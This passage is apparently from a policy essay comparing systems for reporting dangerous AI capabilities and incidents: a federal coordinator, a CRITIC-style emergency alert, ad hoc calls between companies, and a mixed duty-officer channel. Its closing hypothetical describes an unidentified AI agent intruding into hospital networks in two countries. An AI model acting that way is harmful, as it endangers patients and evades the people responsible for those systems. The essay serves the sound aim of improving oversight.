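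O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is 7 to 67 reports per employee and $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They expect most early reports to come from five to ten companies testing their models roughly every three months. The budget would be too small for a summer like 2026, when OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations, although most of those notices concerned incidents, which the proposal doesn't cover.

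The design names who receives alerts and sets a rule for passing them on, but it does not fully settle what triggers an alert or how soon it must be sent. Many of the experts interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines and cite American cybersecurity rules with limits of 72 hours and one hour as precedents, but they do not choose a figure for AI.

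They also give a hypothetical example of how the system might succeed. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms this, and federal agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. When a hostile state develops a comparable model a year later, it does little damage. The example shows why a warning before release is valuable, but the outcome depends on the agencies having a year to make repairs. If the hostile state had caught up in two months, they might have had time to repair only the most important systems.

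Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader alternative the same month in *Message Incoming*. Their voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST, would accept reports of any AI incident or hazard under the OECD's definitions and cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Contributors who let others see a redacted version of their reports could get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. This would reward sharing without threatening anyone, although a company with a damaging secret may decide that access to other companies' reports isn't worth revealing it.

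The coordinator proposal relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to give the government safety test results. The Trump administration reversed the order in January 2025. That December, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the Future Society, a nonprofit, was calling for a national AI incident database and that several other organisations supported the idea. Federal bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models had stalled in Congress by November 2026, according to the Slovenian article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in Delo.

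Parts of the idea exist in other forms. CAISSI accepts voluntary reports, and the White House task force is designing its own reporting process. Delo puts CAISSI's annual budget at $15 million, nearly twice the sum proposed for the coordinator, but it also has to cover testing and standards. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for incident reports from developers and the public. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises it for omitting whistleblower protection, which O'Brien and colleagues had included.

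### CRITIC and dangerous AI capabilities

The US government set up the Critical Information Communications system (CRITIC) in 1959 to send urgent intelligence about national security threats to the President and other top officials. In its first year, the time this intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA report. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests adapting CRITIC to warn of dangerous AI capabilities.

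The most detailed public description of CRITIC is from 1979 and may be outdated. Then, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could transmit it. An automated system delivered it to every intended recipient at once and interrupted less urgent traffic. The State Department still holds exercises whose goal is to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed the AI version for a hypothetical project in which the US government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. The report takes no position on whether the government should do this. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. These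 routine reports could go through normal channels. An unexpected danger would require an emergency message, which officials or contractors could write. The NSA would deliver it at the same time to the President and the relevant teams in the project, including those that audit it and monitor its risks.

The threshold for reporting would be lower than the threshold for stopping work, so leaders would hear of a capability before it became intolerable. An alert that arrives in ten minutes does little good if the model keeps training while officials discuss it, so even junior technical staff could have a training run halted at once through a designated colleague. They might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and the project's board would have the final say on a longer pause.

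CRITIC speeds up the delivery of a message that somebody has already decided to write. In the Medicare case, a similar system inside the Australian government could have saved most of the nine days between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office, but it would not have shortened the delay before the email. Giving one agency sole authority to transmit protects the President from a flood of messages, but a mistake or technical failure at that agency could stop every warning.

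As of early December 2026, private companies were still developing the leading American models, so the government project that the design assumes did not exist. The NSA's new role in AI reporting is to receive developers' voluntary reports, not to carry emergency alerts. CRITIC would be hard to copy more fully across several private companies, whose staff mostly can't use classified networks. The design also leaves out rival developers, hospitals and foreign governments, because every recipient is inside the US government or its project.

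### The case for ad hoc notice

Those who favour ad hoc notice can make this argument:

1. People need judgement and context to interpret an unclear finding.
2. People who trust one another exchange information more candidly than formal bodies do.
3. The field is small enough for everyone who matters to telephone one another.
4. Formality therefore costs more than it gains.

Unclear findings need judgement. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the attack, and they identified the attacker by comparing that evidence directly. A form with fixed fields might have missed the connection. This is a reason to let specialists talk to each other early, but a standing system can do that too if it employs people who exercise judgement.

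Personal contact plausibly encourages candour. An engineer may tell a former colleague "this looks bad, but I may have misread it" but would not put that on a government form. MeriTalk reported that Jay Clayton, head of the White House task force, has called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. However, personal contact doesn't always produce candour: the Medicare breach didn't come up when Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister. Formal rules can also make people more open. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that legal uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine sharing, and recommends clearer frameworks and protections.

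A developer can telephone the few other companies that train frontier models, but not everyone who runs an AI agent or might be harmed by one. Six companies need 15 separate relationships for each to know all the others. A hundred organisations would need 4,950, or only 100 if each dealt with a central desk, and far more than a hundred already need warnings. By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

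A formal system would be inexpensive by the standards of this industry. In October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its old records, so 16 days of that search would have paid for the proposed coordinator for a year. The more serious drawback is that formal reporting may make companies more cautious. Lawyers may want to read an official report, and the company sending it may leave out its most useful guesses. This is a strong reason not to replace telephone calls with forms, and O'Brien and colleagues don't propose to. They describe their coordinator as a "floor" and would still let a company warn a trusted contact directly.

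The argument is therefore most convincing for the first few hours after a discovery, among specialists at a handful of large companies. It doesn't show that those companies should have no other channel.

### Who misses the call

Ad hoc notice favours people who already know each other. A researcher at a large American laboratory may have former colleagues at three others, while a small developer in Nairobi or a health ministry in Montevideo may have no one to call. Frequent meetings can widen these networks, but a company can still lose its best link to a rival when one person changes jobs.

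Private calls also leave others little to learn from. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how Frontier Model Forum members implement and use their information-sharing agreement. If outsiders can't tell how a signed agreement works, they will learn even less about unrecorded calls. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone shares a factual record. A log of who called whom and when could provide part of that record without revealing the details of the calls.

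The strongest objection to ad hoc notice is that a developer may benefit from delaying a warning, even if it values its relationships with other companies. Defenders can reply that repeated dealings keep companies honest, since one that withholds warnings may stop receiving them. But this works only if the other companies find out about the withholding, and often they won't.

After the Medicare case, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He was there to apologise, which made it a poor occasion to defend ad hoc notice, and a large company can comply with reporting rules more easily than its smaller competitors. Still, OpenAI has perhaps the most experience of sending such notices, and it was willing to give up some of its choice about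 when to send them.

### A permanent channel with wide discretion

A mixed form would fix the recipient and the deadline but leave most of the content to the sender. It could work with four rules:

- Each developer and authority has a duty officer whom the others can telephone at any hour.
- A developer calls within 24 hours of suspecting that its system has affected an outsider, or that others face the same hazard.
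- The caller chooses how much to explain, but must say what happened, when, and who may be affected, or admit to not knowing.
- The duty officer logs the call and tells the caller within a day who else has received the warning.

This would preserve the conversation valued by supporters of ad hoc notice. The sender wouldn't have to search for a contact or classify the event, and a new kind of hazard wouldn't need its own box on a form. An authority could later check the log to see whether companies had called in time.

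A reluctant company could abuse this discretion by calling on time but reporting only "an anomaly in testing". The duty officer therefore needs enough technical knowledge to ask probing questions and the authority to require a written follow-up, perhaps within 72 hours. The deadline for the call still depends on when the company admits it first suspected a problem, so investigators would need access to its internal messages after a serious failure.

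Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. O'Brien and colleagues budgeted $400,000 a year for each member of staff, so five people would cost $2 million a year. A frontier developer or a large country could easily afford that. Smaller developers and countries would need to share a desk, and the organisers would have to make sure it also served members who contributed little money.

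The rules would need regular revision. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends formal recognition, provisions for renewal and room to expand the channel's scope and membership. These recommendations would also suit a wider network. Participants could also borrow CRITIC's drills, since an unannounced overnight test call would show whether anyone answers.

### An ambiguous biology result

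Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model can help with dangerous work in biology. Three of five expert graders think its answers would substantially help a novice, and two disagree. The model may also have seen some of the questions during training, which would make the result misleading. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks.

Under ad hoc notice, the head of biosecurity could ring a trusted counterpart at another company that evening, who might recognise the problem with the questions and suggest a better test. That would be faster and more useful than most formal reports. But if the test confirmed the danger, nothing would require the company to tell the government before release. According to Shorouk News, a June 2026 executive order provides for testing before release, but only voluntarily.

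The coordinator would bring in official expertise, including laboratories that could check the finding. The company might first argue that a divided panel doesn't show a dangerous capability, so the result isn't reportable. If the company did report it, the coordinator would send the result to the whole biology working group. O'Brien and colleagues list a dozen bodies for that group, not counting those that would join every group. Sending an uncertain and sensitive finding to that many readers risks leaks, so it would be wiser to consult two or three specialists first.

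The mixed form would probably work best. The developer would tell a duty officer that the result was disputed and that release was three weeks away, and the officer would find an independent specialist and set a date for a second call. Speed matters less here than making sure someone outside the company knows about the result before release. If an intruder had already copied the model, however, officials would need a full warning immediately.

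### An unidentified agent in two hospitals

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, security staff at a Canadian hospital notice an intruder that behaves like an AI agent. Two hours later, a hospital in Uruguay sees similar activity. No patient has been harmed, neither hospital knows about the other's incident, and nobody knows who is running the agent.

Ad hoc notice would depend on luck. The Canadian hospital might know someone at one AI company, who could spend hours searching the company's records and find nothing, while another developer might be responsible without knowing it. The Uruguayan hospital might not know anyone at any AI company. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to realise that they were dealing with the same attack, even though they were already in contact.

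A standing system could do much better if it accepted reports from victims. Each hospital would report to its national cybersecurity centre. The centres would exchange the suspicious addresses and times, then send them to every large developer with a deadline for replies. An agent spreading between countries might also meet the test for joint action in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which is whether containing an incident requires coordination across borders.

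Neither proposed American design would provide this. The coordinator is for reports about capabilities, and O'Brien and colleagues leave other countries' systems to later research. The CRITIC adaptation could inform the President within minutes, but it has no route to a hospital in Montevideo. A government channel between the two countries wouldn't be enough either, because governments first have to get the information from the companies, as Delo points out about the planned link between Washington and Beijing.

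The mixed form would work here only if it left less to discretion. Every developer needs the same addresses and times in the same format so that all can search at once, and every developer has to reply, even if it finds nothing. If one didn't reply, the hospitals could be unsure whether to keep looking. The duty officers should also warn other hospitals without waiting for anyone to identify the agent's owner. The warning should list signs to look for and state clearly that the agent's origin is unknown.
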